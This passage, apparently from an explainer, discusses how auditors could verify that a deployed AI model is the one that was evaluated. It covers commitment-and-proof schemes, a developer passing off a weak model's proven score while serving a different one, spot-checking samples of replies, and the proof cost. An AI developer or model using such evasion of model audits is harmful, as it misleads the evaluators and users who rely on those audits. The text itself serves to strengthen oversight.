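The reader also can't tell whether the public gets the same model. A developer could commit to a weak model, prove its score and then serve a stronger one. The hash, commitment and proof would be the same as those of an honest developer who served the weak model. Even a model that matches its commitment may be much simpler than its size suggests. Song cites a 2026 attack by Gong, Liu and Li in which a nominally large model answers from its committed weights, but those weights are so simple that it needs very little computation.

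*AViD Workshop 2026* describes the missing step, which is to show an auditor or user that the running model is the one outsiders evaluated. The developer would have to prove its replies to ordinary users against the same commitment. Ticong points out that users need to get that commitment from a trusted source other than the service they are checking, and the evaluator would be an obvious choice.

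Checking a sample of replies might be enough. If a company used a different model for 5% of replies, 60 random checks would catch at least one substitution about 95% of the time, as long as the company couldn't predict which replies it would have to prove. But in Song's trial with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, producing a proof took about 103 times as long as producing the reply. At that rate, proving even 1% of replies would roughly double the computing bill. Even if the weights matched, the public version might still have tools, instructions or filters that the tested version lacked.
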